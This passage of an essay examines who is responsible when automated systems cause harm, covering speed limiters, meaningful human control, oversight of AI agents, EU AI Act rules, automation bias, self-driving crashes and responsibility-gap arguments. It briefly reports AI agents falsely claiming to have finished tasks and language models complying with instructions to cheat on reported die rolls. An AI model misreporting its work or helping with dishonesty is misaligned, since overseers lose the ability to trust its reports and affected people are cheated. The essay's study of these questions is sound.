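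If the limiter keeps the father to 30 miles an hour and his daughter dies, he is not to blame for arriving late, because he could not have driven faster. Whoever decided against an exception for emergencies, whether Parliament or the manufacturer, is responsible for the lack of one. They made a choice about such cases in advance and should have to defend it. They might be able to, because if emergencies like this are rare and many drivers would abuse an exception, a limiter without one could save more lives.

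Brownsword suggests that self-driving cars may need a human override for such emergencies, and gives the example of rushing someone to hospital. The same feature in a speed limiter would let drivers speed for bad reasons. The car could record every use, and drivers could have to justify each one afterwards. That would bring back much of the ordinary law, since drivers would again decide for themselves whether to break the limit and then answer for the decision.

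### Credit for complying

Two drivers pass a school at 20 miles an hour in cars with speed limiters. One is pressing the accelerator to the floor, and only the limiter is holding him back. The other is driving slowly because she has seen the children, and her limiter never activates. The first driver deserves no credit for his speed. He may deserve blame for trying to go faster, although England has no offence of attempted speeding.

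The second driver could not have broken the limit either. Brownsword's account of dignity suggests that doing right has its full worth only when one could have done wrong. If so, she seems to lose some credit too. Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black suggests that she deserves as much credit as she would without the limiter. Black's readiness to intervene did not change why Jones acted, and the limiter does not change why she drove slowly. If this is right, the freedom to do otherwise that Günther describes is not necessary for every responsible act. The limiter does, however, make it harder for other people to tell the two drivers apart.

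A driver who chooses to have a limiter fitted can also take credit for what it does. Günther mentions Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without falling prey to them. Once tied up, he could not have gone to them, but he owed his safety to his own earlier judgement. This reasoning applies tracing to praise, and it gives no credit to the driver with his foot to the floor if the law required the limiter.

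### Fewer occasions to obey or disobey

The law assumes that people can understand rules and act on them, and none of this makes that assumption false. A driver with a speed limiter still has both abilities, and still has to use them when deciding whether to overtake or look at a phone. The assumption applies even when the technology blocks an attempt to break a rule. A clerk who tries to transfer her employer's money to herself can be guilty of attempted theft even if the payment software stops her.

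*In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) predicts that by that year technological management will exist alongside legal, moral and social norms. People would then have fewer occasions to obey or break the law, but the law could still make the same assumption about them on the remaining occasions. The assumption would be false if courts began punishing people for what a system had made unavoidable, although the requirement of a voluntary act already gives courts a reason not to. It would also be false if people lost the relevant abilities through disuse, as Günther fears. A society like the one in Lucy's thought experiment might conceivably have that effect, but speed limiters alone almost certainly would not.

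## Human approval and supervision of automated decisions

A speed limiter doesn't let the driver decide, but many systems leave the final decision to a person. The software recommends an action for somebody to approve, or it acts while somebody watches and can stop it. In case 2, the benefits officer approved a mistaken recommendation to stop a payment, though she could have refused it.

People can be responsible for harm they fail to prevent. Gardner's falling man may be responsible if he could have shouted a warning, but he has nothing to explain if he never saw the person in his way. Similarly, the officer's responsibility depends on what she was able to notice and do, and her signature on the form is weak evidence of either.

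### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" became a popular demand in the debate about autonomous weapons before anyone had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its definition on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. It treats the software as part of the mechanism through which people act and sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

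A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A benefits system could fail in a similar way if it stopped paying people who missed an appointment, on the grounds that most of them had found work. It would also stop paying someone who missed the appointment because he was in hospital, although the agency still had good reason to pay him.

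Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it is likely to have, and that other people may fairly hold her responsible for those effects. "Tracing" has a broader meaning here than in the story of the drunken captain, where it connected a man with his own earlier choice, because the person may now be a designer who has never met the operator.

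Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must be able to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition. The same could easily happen at a benefits agency. The developer knows that the software handles hospital patients badly and expects officers to catch the errors, while the officers know they are signing the decisions but assume the developer has made sure that the software handles these patients correctly.

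On this definition, human approval is not enough for control, since the person approving may have no idea what the system is doing. Approval isn't necessary either, since a weapon that selects its own targets could be under meaningful control if its commanders understood it well and used it only where it would act as they intended. A decision made under meaningful control can still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful control over it, which is why he is culpable.

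The definition is less helpful for deciding who should answer for a particular mistake, because it describes the whole arrangement of people and machines. A ministry could have meaningful control over a benefits system that its officers do not understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly fill this gap with a duty to check in advance. A pilot should find out before take-off whether the plane's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he doesn't check and later cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because of that earlier failure. If he reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors who had done their jobs badly, the responsibility may be theirs. This duty is fair to pilots, who can refuse to fly, but less fair to a junior benefits officer, who would probably soon lose her job if she refused to use the agency's software.

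### Setting the terms in advance

Approving each decision is impractical when a system makes many small ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, the agent saves her very little time, but if she only looks at the overall pattern later, the harm may already be done. Suppose the agent turns down meetings for sensible reasons, such as a slot being taken. Over a week, most of the people it turns down are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising students one of her most important duties, but she would not have wanted to stop any single refusal.

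Their solution is for her to do much of the overseeing before the agent starts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and lets the agent continue. She still intervenes while it is working, but mainly in the situations specified in the agenda.

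If the agent harms someone, she owes that person an explanation even if she was not at fault. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. She might justify the agenda, or admit that it was inadequate but show that nobody could have expected her to know this. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If the agenda was good and the software failed to follow it, the provider of the software has to answer too.

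Answerability of this kind requires less self-governance than guilt does. The group leader must have governed herself when she set the terms, but she need not have chosen, or even known about, the refusal that caused the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for unforeseeable harm, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that taking precautions against a *type* of harm is already a response to those reasons. This reply is convincing if the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person in some unexpected way, since anyone delegating their correspondence should think about confidentiality. It is less convincing for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms that her role required her to guard against, which helps only if we can say what the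 role covers.

They also admit that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can turn into "oversight theatre", which looks like control but changes nothing. Inspection depends on accurate records, and they cite tests in which AI agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents that people cannot properly oversee.

In case 2, someone other than the officer decided what would count as a reason to stop a payment and which cases the software would mark as doubtful. On this account, the claimant should demand an explanation from that person first.

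### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, so the Act would cover case 2 if the officer worked in an EU country. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that developed it, must supply it in a form that enables overseers to:

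- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt police and border authorities.

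According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable for missing an error. Neither specifies how much time she must have, though it would be hard to argue that someone with ten seconds for each case can oversee anything effectively.

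These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits agency that installs its software before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could wait until 2030 to comply.

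### How well people check

Being aware of automation bias probably does little to prevent it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. They all had the image in front of them, so they had the information they needed to disagree.

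The effect is not always so large. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but seemed to make them worse.

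Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) studied decisions more like the benefits officer's. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants received advice that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. This suggests that people may defer too readily to advice in general. We don't normally excuse an official who signs whatever a colleague gives her, so it is a poor excuse by itself that the advice came from a computer.

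Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing out that an officer reviews every decision, even if the reviews achieve almost nothing.

One reply is that a poor check may be better than none. If software wrongly stops a hundred payments and officers catch twenty of the mistakes, twenty families are better off, provided everything else stays the same. But an agency might not have bought such unreliable software without the promise of human review, in which case the reviews helped cause the other eighty mistakes. A better reply is that the law can require proof that the oversight works. Green similarly recommends that agencies be required to justify using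 an algorithm and produce evidence for the kind of oversight they propose, and that the public be able to review both. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support such a requirement if regulators are willing to test whether overseers catch errors.

### Drivers who hand over control

People were blaming automatic devices in court long before modern AI. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey motorist accused of speeding blamed his cruise control. The court held that someone who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it and is just as responsible if the device fails to do what the law requires of the driver.

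In *State v. Baker* (1977), Baker was driving at 77 miles an hour in Kansas, where the limit was 55. He said the cruise control had stuck and that he had tried to turn it off and brake. The court upheld his conviction because speeding was a strict liability offence and he had chosen to hand over part of the driving. It distinguished his case from those of drivers whose brakes or throttle had failed, because brakes and throttles are essential parts of a car, whereas nobody has to use cruise control.

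This is tracing again. Baker may have had little control over his speed when he broke the law, but he had control when he switched on the device. The reasoning is acceptable for a traffic fine but would be much less so for a serious crime, because switching on a cruise control that has always worked is not reckless. It also depends on the device being optional. If all new cars came with automatic speed control that drivers could not turn off, a driver whose speed control failed would be in the same position as one whose brakes failed.

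Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel of a self-driving Uber test car when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The investigators thought Vasquez could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. The company had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

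Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what the automated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

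The person nearest to an accident is sometimes the one who could have prevented it. Vasquez could have watched the road, as Uber paid her to do. A boring job makes inattention understandable, but it doesn't force anyone to look at a phone. Elish's concept is still useful here, because it also draws attention to how blame is shared out. Uber knew that people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and it could do more about this than Vasquez could. It seems right that she was held to account, and wrong that nobody at Uber faced charges.

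Unlike Vasquez, who was a test operator, Kevin Aziz Riad was a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In December 2019 his car left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit another car, killing two people. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation. Neither his case nor Vasquez's went to a full trial, so neither established how far relying on automation reduces a driver's guilt. Civil juries can divide the blame, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it found Tesla partly liable for a death in the Benavides case.

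### Hiding behind a system

Elish is concerned about people who receive too much blame, while Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), are concerned about people who escape it. They use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone obscures their responsibility by letting a technology take an action, so that others do not demand an explanation for the results. A manager who wants to cut spending might choose software that stops payments on slight evidence, and then tell the people who lose money that "the system" found them ineligible.

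Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. The program rated Loomis as high-risk on all three of its scales, using a formula that was a trade secret. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to prison but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 and ruled that judges may consider such scores but must not treat them as decisive.

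Everyone relies on tools and experts, and doing so is not agency laundering if the person can still give reasons for the decision. A doctor who orders a blood test is not evading responsibility for the diagnosis, because she can explain why she trusts the test and what else she considered. If the judge had given no reason for the sentence except the bar charts, Loomis would have had no reasoning to challenge. The judge accepted responsibility for the sentence by giving other reasons, though a sceptic may wonder whether the score influenced how he saw those reasons.

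Some people do seem to find it easier to act badly through a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

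| How participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose a set of examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. The figure for the dial may exaggerate the difference, because only people who chose the most accurate setting counted as honest. Someone who left the dial near the middle might not have thought of this as lying. But many people turned it all the way to "maximize profit", and it is hard to believe they did not know what they were asking for.

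In a third study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for humans and AI models. They did not ask the models to cheat significantly more than they asked the humans. About half of the humans told to cheat fully refused, even though they would have earned more by obeying. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, an employer who replaces staff with software that follows such instructions loses people who might have refused.

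These participants delegated a task, whereas the benefits officer approved a decision, so the experiments have little bearing on her. They are more relevant to her manager. A manager who tells a developer to "maximise savings" without asking how the software will do it is still governing himself, and his ignorance of the details is no excuse if he preferred not to know them.

### The risk of overruling the software

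Overseers may also have their own reasons to defer. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
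|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI detected the problem | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who disagreed with the AI and were wrong fared worst. Agreeing with the AI protected radiologists little or no more than not using AI. Information about how often the AI made mistakes tended to help radiologists.

The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as real jurors do. Their reaction was partly reasonable, since a warning from good software is a reason to look again. But jurors see only the cases that end in a lawsuit, not the patients who avoided an unnecessary operation because the radiologist ignored a false alarm. A radiologist who knows this has a motive to accept the AI's positive findings even when she disagrees with them, which defeats the purpose of having her review them.

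### Whether the benefits officer is responsible

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists common problems for people who supervise automated weapons: they know too little, have too little time, and can be misled by how a system presents information. Civilian overseers face the same problems and also need the power to act on what they find. So the benefits officer's responsibility depends on her time, information, authority and competence.

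Suppose the claimant missed an appointment because he was in hospital, and his file contained a letter from the hospital. The officer had fifteen minutes for the case and could open the file with one click. She knew that the software did not read letters, and her manager did not object when officers overruled it. She approved the recommendation without opening the file. In this version she is morally responsible for the mistake. Automation bias may explain why she didn't look, but she was still able to govern herself, because she could recognise the reason for looking and act on it.

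Her responsibility changes if she lacks one of these things. If she has to decide 240 cases in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each. She might still be to blame for missing a letter at the top of the file, but not for missing one on page forty. If the letter is in a database that she cannot open, more time would not help her. She could refuse every recommendation, but then she would continue payments to people who were not entitled to them, with no better grounds than she had for stopping payments.

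Lack of authority is different because it can leave her judgement unaffected. If she reads the letter and realises that the claimant is entitled to the money, but approves the recommendation because her manager fires people who overrule the software, she knows she is doing wrong. The threat to her job reduces her blame but does not remove it. If the software sends out the decision whatever she enters, her approval makes no difference to the claimant, and she is not responsible for the lost payment.

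Her competence depends partly on her earlier conduct. She had no reason to look for a letter if nobody told her that the software ignores them and nothing suggested it. But if she skipped the training session that explained this, she can be responsible, through tracing, for what she later failed to notice, much as the pilot is responsible for not checking his plane.

When the officer lacks what she needs, it is usually because somebody decided that she would have to manage without it. A manager who sets a target of 240 cases a day can work out that this allows two minutes for each. He governed himself when he set the target, and it makes more sense to blame him for the errors it predictably causes than to blame the officer who tries to meet it.

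She may still have done something wrong herself. If she knows she cannot check the cases but signs forms stating that she has reviewed the evidence, she is responsible for making false statements. Her signature may also help keep the system running, because anyone who looks into a complaint will find it and assume that somebody checked.

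## The argument that autonomous machines leave nobody responsible

The benefits officer in case 2 could have refused the software's recommendation. In case 3 nobody had that chance, because the purchasing agent placed its order and lied to the supplier while no one at the firm was watching. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone ought to answer for a harm like this but nobody meets the conditions for answering.

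*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced this argument by comparing learning machines with ordinary products. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Responsibility depends on control, and manufacturers pass control to users by telling them what the product will do. Nobody can do this fully for a machine that keeps learning, because its behaviour comes to depend on the data it receives in use.

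In one of his examples, a lift system in an office tower learns by trial and error to keep waiting times short. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will work as well as possible in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait isn't an ordinary defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

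The argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine can predict or control its behaviour well enough.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias says little about premise 3, because he is mainly interested in the people involved. He thinks society will not give up learning machines, so it will have to find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

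### Weapons, retribution and explanations

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considers whom to try instead. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if the aircraft has learned to make choices that they could not predict or control. The commander who sent it out looks like a better candidate, since commanders already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it would be unfair to punish the commander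 for its choices. We cannot punish the aircraft either, because it cannot suffer. Because a just war requires that someone can answer for the killing, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many decisions of their own for a commander to control them but understand too little to be fully responsible. Yet a commander who uses child soldiers does not escape responsibility. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. He was convicted for using the children, not for the killings they committed, so the case only partly answers Sparrow's worry that nobody is responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke responds to that worry by pointing to the military chain of command,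 which already determines how soldiers and their superiors share responsibility.

Outside war, Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), distinguishes having nobody to pay for a harm from having nobody to punish for it. Strict liability or public insurance could solve the payment problem, but the punishment problem is harder. Danaher cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want the punishment to match the culprit's blame. He argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits and often find none, because the robot lacks the necessary mental capacities and its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly risked it.

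Danaher accepts that nobody who deserves punishment escapes it in such a case. The gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he fears that people will satisfy their desire by punishing a scapegoat. His argument is therefore partly a prediction about public feeling, which could be true even if Matthias's argument is unsound.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this debate concentrates too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

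| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented an avoidable car crash |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who used AI cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A government relies on a private company's system |
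| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability or will to fulfil it | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of their product |

Even without computers, a large bureaucracy can divide a decision among so many people that none of them can explain it, so machines that learn are not the only cause of such gaps. The gaps also require different remedies. A court could find who was to blame for the doctor's mistake without giving the patient an explanation, and a hospital could explain the mistake fully even if nobody deserved blame.

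### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

Matthias's first two premises are about control over what a machine does on a particular occasion, but people also control whether it is released. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite. This unpredictability is a reason to keep the dog on a lead, and it doesn't excuse her when the dog bites someone.

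This is the same kind of tracing that makes the drunken captain responsible for his shipwreck. Applied to machines, it has these steps:

1. Someone chose to release the machine or leave it running, and controlled that choice.
2. She knew, or should have known, that it might cause this kind of harm.
3. She had no good enough reason to take the risk, or failed to take reasonable precautions.
4. The harm resulted from that risk.
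5. So she is responsible for the harm, even though she could not predict or control the particular act that caused it.

Matthias comes close to this in a footnote, where he says the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". If one of those dangers then harms somebody, it is hard to see why the manufacturer should be responsible for the sale but not for the harm.

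In another footnote he dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true, but a manufacturer needs this sort of figure to decide whether to sell lifts. If it knew that three in every hundred would fall, not knowing which three would not excuse it for selling them.

Another problem with premise 2 is that people can limit machine behavior they cannot predict. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. Its makers may not have expected it to gallop, but they could have fitted motors too weak to hurt anyone.

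Tracing a harm back to people's earlier choices does not always lead to someone who is to blame. Step 2 fails if nobody could have known about that kind of harm, and step 3 fails if the risk was worth taking, as in Matthias's example of a cancer-detection program for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers deliberately made it more likely to give a false alarm than to miss a cancer. A healthy patient frightened by a false alarm has been harmed, but the programmers made the right choice.

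Even when tracing succeeds, the fault it uncovers may be small compared with the harm. Suppose an engineer skips one routine test of a delivery robot, and the robot kills four people at a bus stop. Danaher argues that blame for the makers of autonomous robots is often too weak to match the harm, especially when a large team shares the blame. He rejects the solution of treating everyone who builds a powerful autonomous machine as reckless, because it is unfair to designers who had no reason to expect what their machine did.

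He is right about the unfairness, but small faults have always been able to cause terrible harm. A driver who glances at her phone may kill a cyclist or, with luck, nobody. In England the maximum sentence for causing death by careless driving is five years, while murder carries a life sentence. Bereaved families often find careless drivers' sentences too short, which supports Danaher's prediction about how people will react to robots. Autonomous machines could make such cases more common, and one fault in widely used software could kill many people at once.

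His point about large teams is less convincing, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide. If ten engineers each knowingly ignore the same alarming test result, each may deserve as much blame as one engineer who ignored it alone.

### Denying or accepting the gap

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that technology does not create a responsibility gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace a machine's act to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If neither a human nor the machine is a suitable target for blame, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken, so again there is no gap. This argument is persuasive about blame but less so about explanations, because a patient who asks her doctor to justify a diagnosis is not making a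 mistaken demand.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for others. They worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. A badly designed self-driving car can therefore have a control gap even if it never hits anyone. Engineers and regulators can correct this gap before an accident, whereas a theory of blame usually starts from the accident. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp goes further and argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into two more precise concepts.

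Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is willing to suppose that responsibility gaps exist but asks why they should worry us. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. But a gap can exist without bothering anyone, like a gap in the hedge around an empty field. Even if Champagne were right about what "responsibility gap" means, Königs could drop the term and ask why it matters that nobody is responsible for some harms.

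Sometimes it may not matter much that nobody is responsible. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society accepts the loss. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think we can accept such accidents with AI too, provided that using it reduces the overall risk and keeps each person's risk as low as technically feasible.

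Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that this leaves open the harder question of what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have established standards for building bridges, but the standard is still unclear for systems that several companies and many users help to shape. The objection shows why it can be difficult to decide whether anyone was careless, but not that someone must have been.

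In his later paper, Danaher argues that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. The choice is tragic because she has a duty to help both, and she may feel guilty for years about the one she fails. She could persuade herself that the choice was easy, or pass it to a colleague, who would bear the same burden. Danaher thinks a machine could sometimes make the choice with less psychological and moral harm, but only if we don't insist on holding somebody responsible for it.

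He does not claim that gaps are always good or that every machine would reduce the burden. Much depends on how the machine works. If the hospital must first tell it how much weight to give to age, someone at the hospital still makes a tragic choice, but away from the bedside and without having met the patients. That may be easier to live with, and the doctor is spared the choice. But the families can reasonably ask the hospital to defend the rule, so the machine has removed less responsibility than it first appears to.

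### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing voluntarily accept responsibility in advance for whatever military robots do. This would provide the responsible person that Sparrow thinks a just war requires.

But blame does not seem to be transferable in this way. A mother who offers to go to prison in place of her son does not become guilty of his crime. If a general promises to accept the blame for a robot and it then does something that nobody could have foreseen, punishing him would hold him to his promise, but he would not deserve it. The promise might still do some good, because a general who expects punishment will be more careful about which robots he uses.

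Kiener (2022) grants for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and asks whether people can close them simply by choosing to. He prefers a more modest commitment, made after the harm. Someone takes on a duty to answer for the harm, for example by facing the victims' questions and apologising, but does not become liable to blame or punishment. This avoids the problem with the general's promise, since people can certainly give themselves new duties. It could close a gap in accountability even if a gap in culpability remains.

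Trystan Goetze thinks that computing professionals often should take responsibility, because they are "morally entangled" with the systems they create. A parent whose young child breaks a neighbour's window normally apologises and offers to pay, even if she supervised the child properly. She would seem callous if she said only that she had done nothing wrong. Goetze believes developers have a similar connection to their systems. The comparison is plausible for a small team that designed a system and still runs it, but less so for a programmer who wrote a few lines of code years ago and has since changed jobs.

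### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to show mathematically that some groups of people and machines cannot have a satisfactory system of accountability. They treat responsibility for a type of outcome as something to divide into shares among all the members of the group, including the machines. A legitimate division must satisfy four axioms:

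- Attributability: a member has a share only if their action affected the chance of the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member has a share above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one machine, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic system that then adapts to her corrections. The machines in the loop must also be sufficiently autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Here, *a* is the lowest result for any machine in the loop, and *n* is the number of members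 in the smallest such loop.

They argue that there are outcomes no member of the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − *a*, so the shares in the loop add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Attributability excludes everyone outside the loop, because the model gives them no effect on these outcomes. Completeness is therefore impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1, which is the case whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. In their example of a trading system, *n* is 3 and *a* is 0.7, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The proof does not need non-vacuity.

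The axioms do assume the disputed link between responsibility and control, and in a stronger form than Matthias's. He claims that people need enough control to be responsible, whereas the foreseeability bound limits a person's share of responsibility to the probability with which they foresaw the outcome. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man foresaw this with a probability of one in six, so his share can be no more than a sixth. Completeness requires someone to take the other five sixths, but nobody else did anything. The axioms therefore produce a gap even without a machine, in a case where almost everyone would hold the man fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga also offer a proof that responsibility can always be divided when *a* is below the threshold, but it assumes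 without argument that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

The claim that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a* is also doubtful, because harm can be predictable even when the machine's choice of action is not. A highly autonomous machine might choose unpredictably among ten actions, nine of which would injure someone. Nobody could tell which action it would choose, but anyone who knew these facts could predict an injury with 90% confidence.

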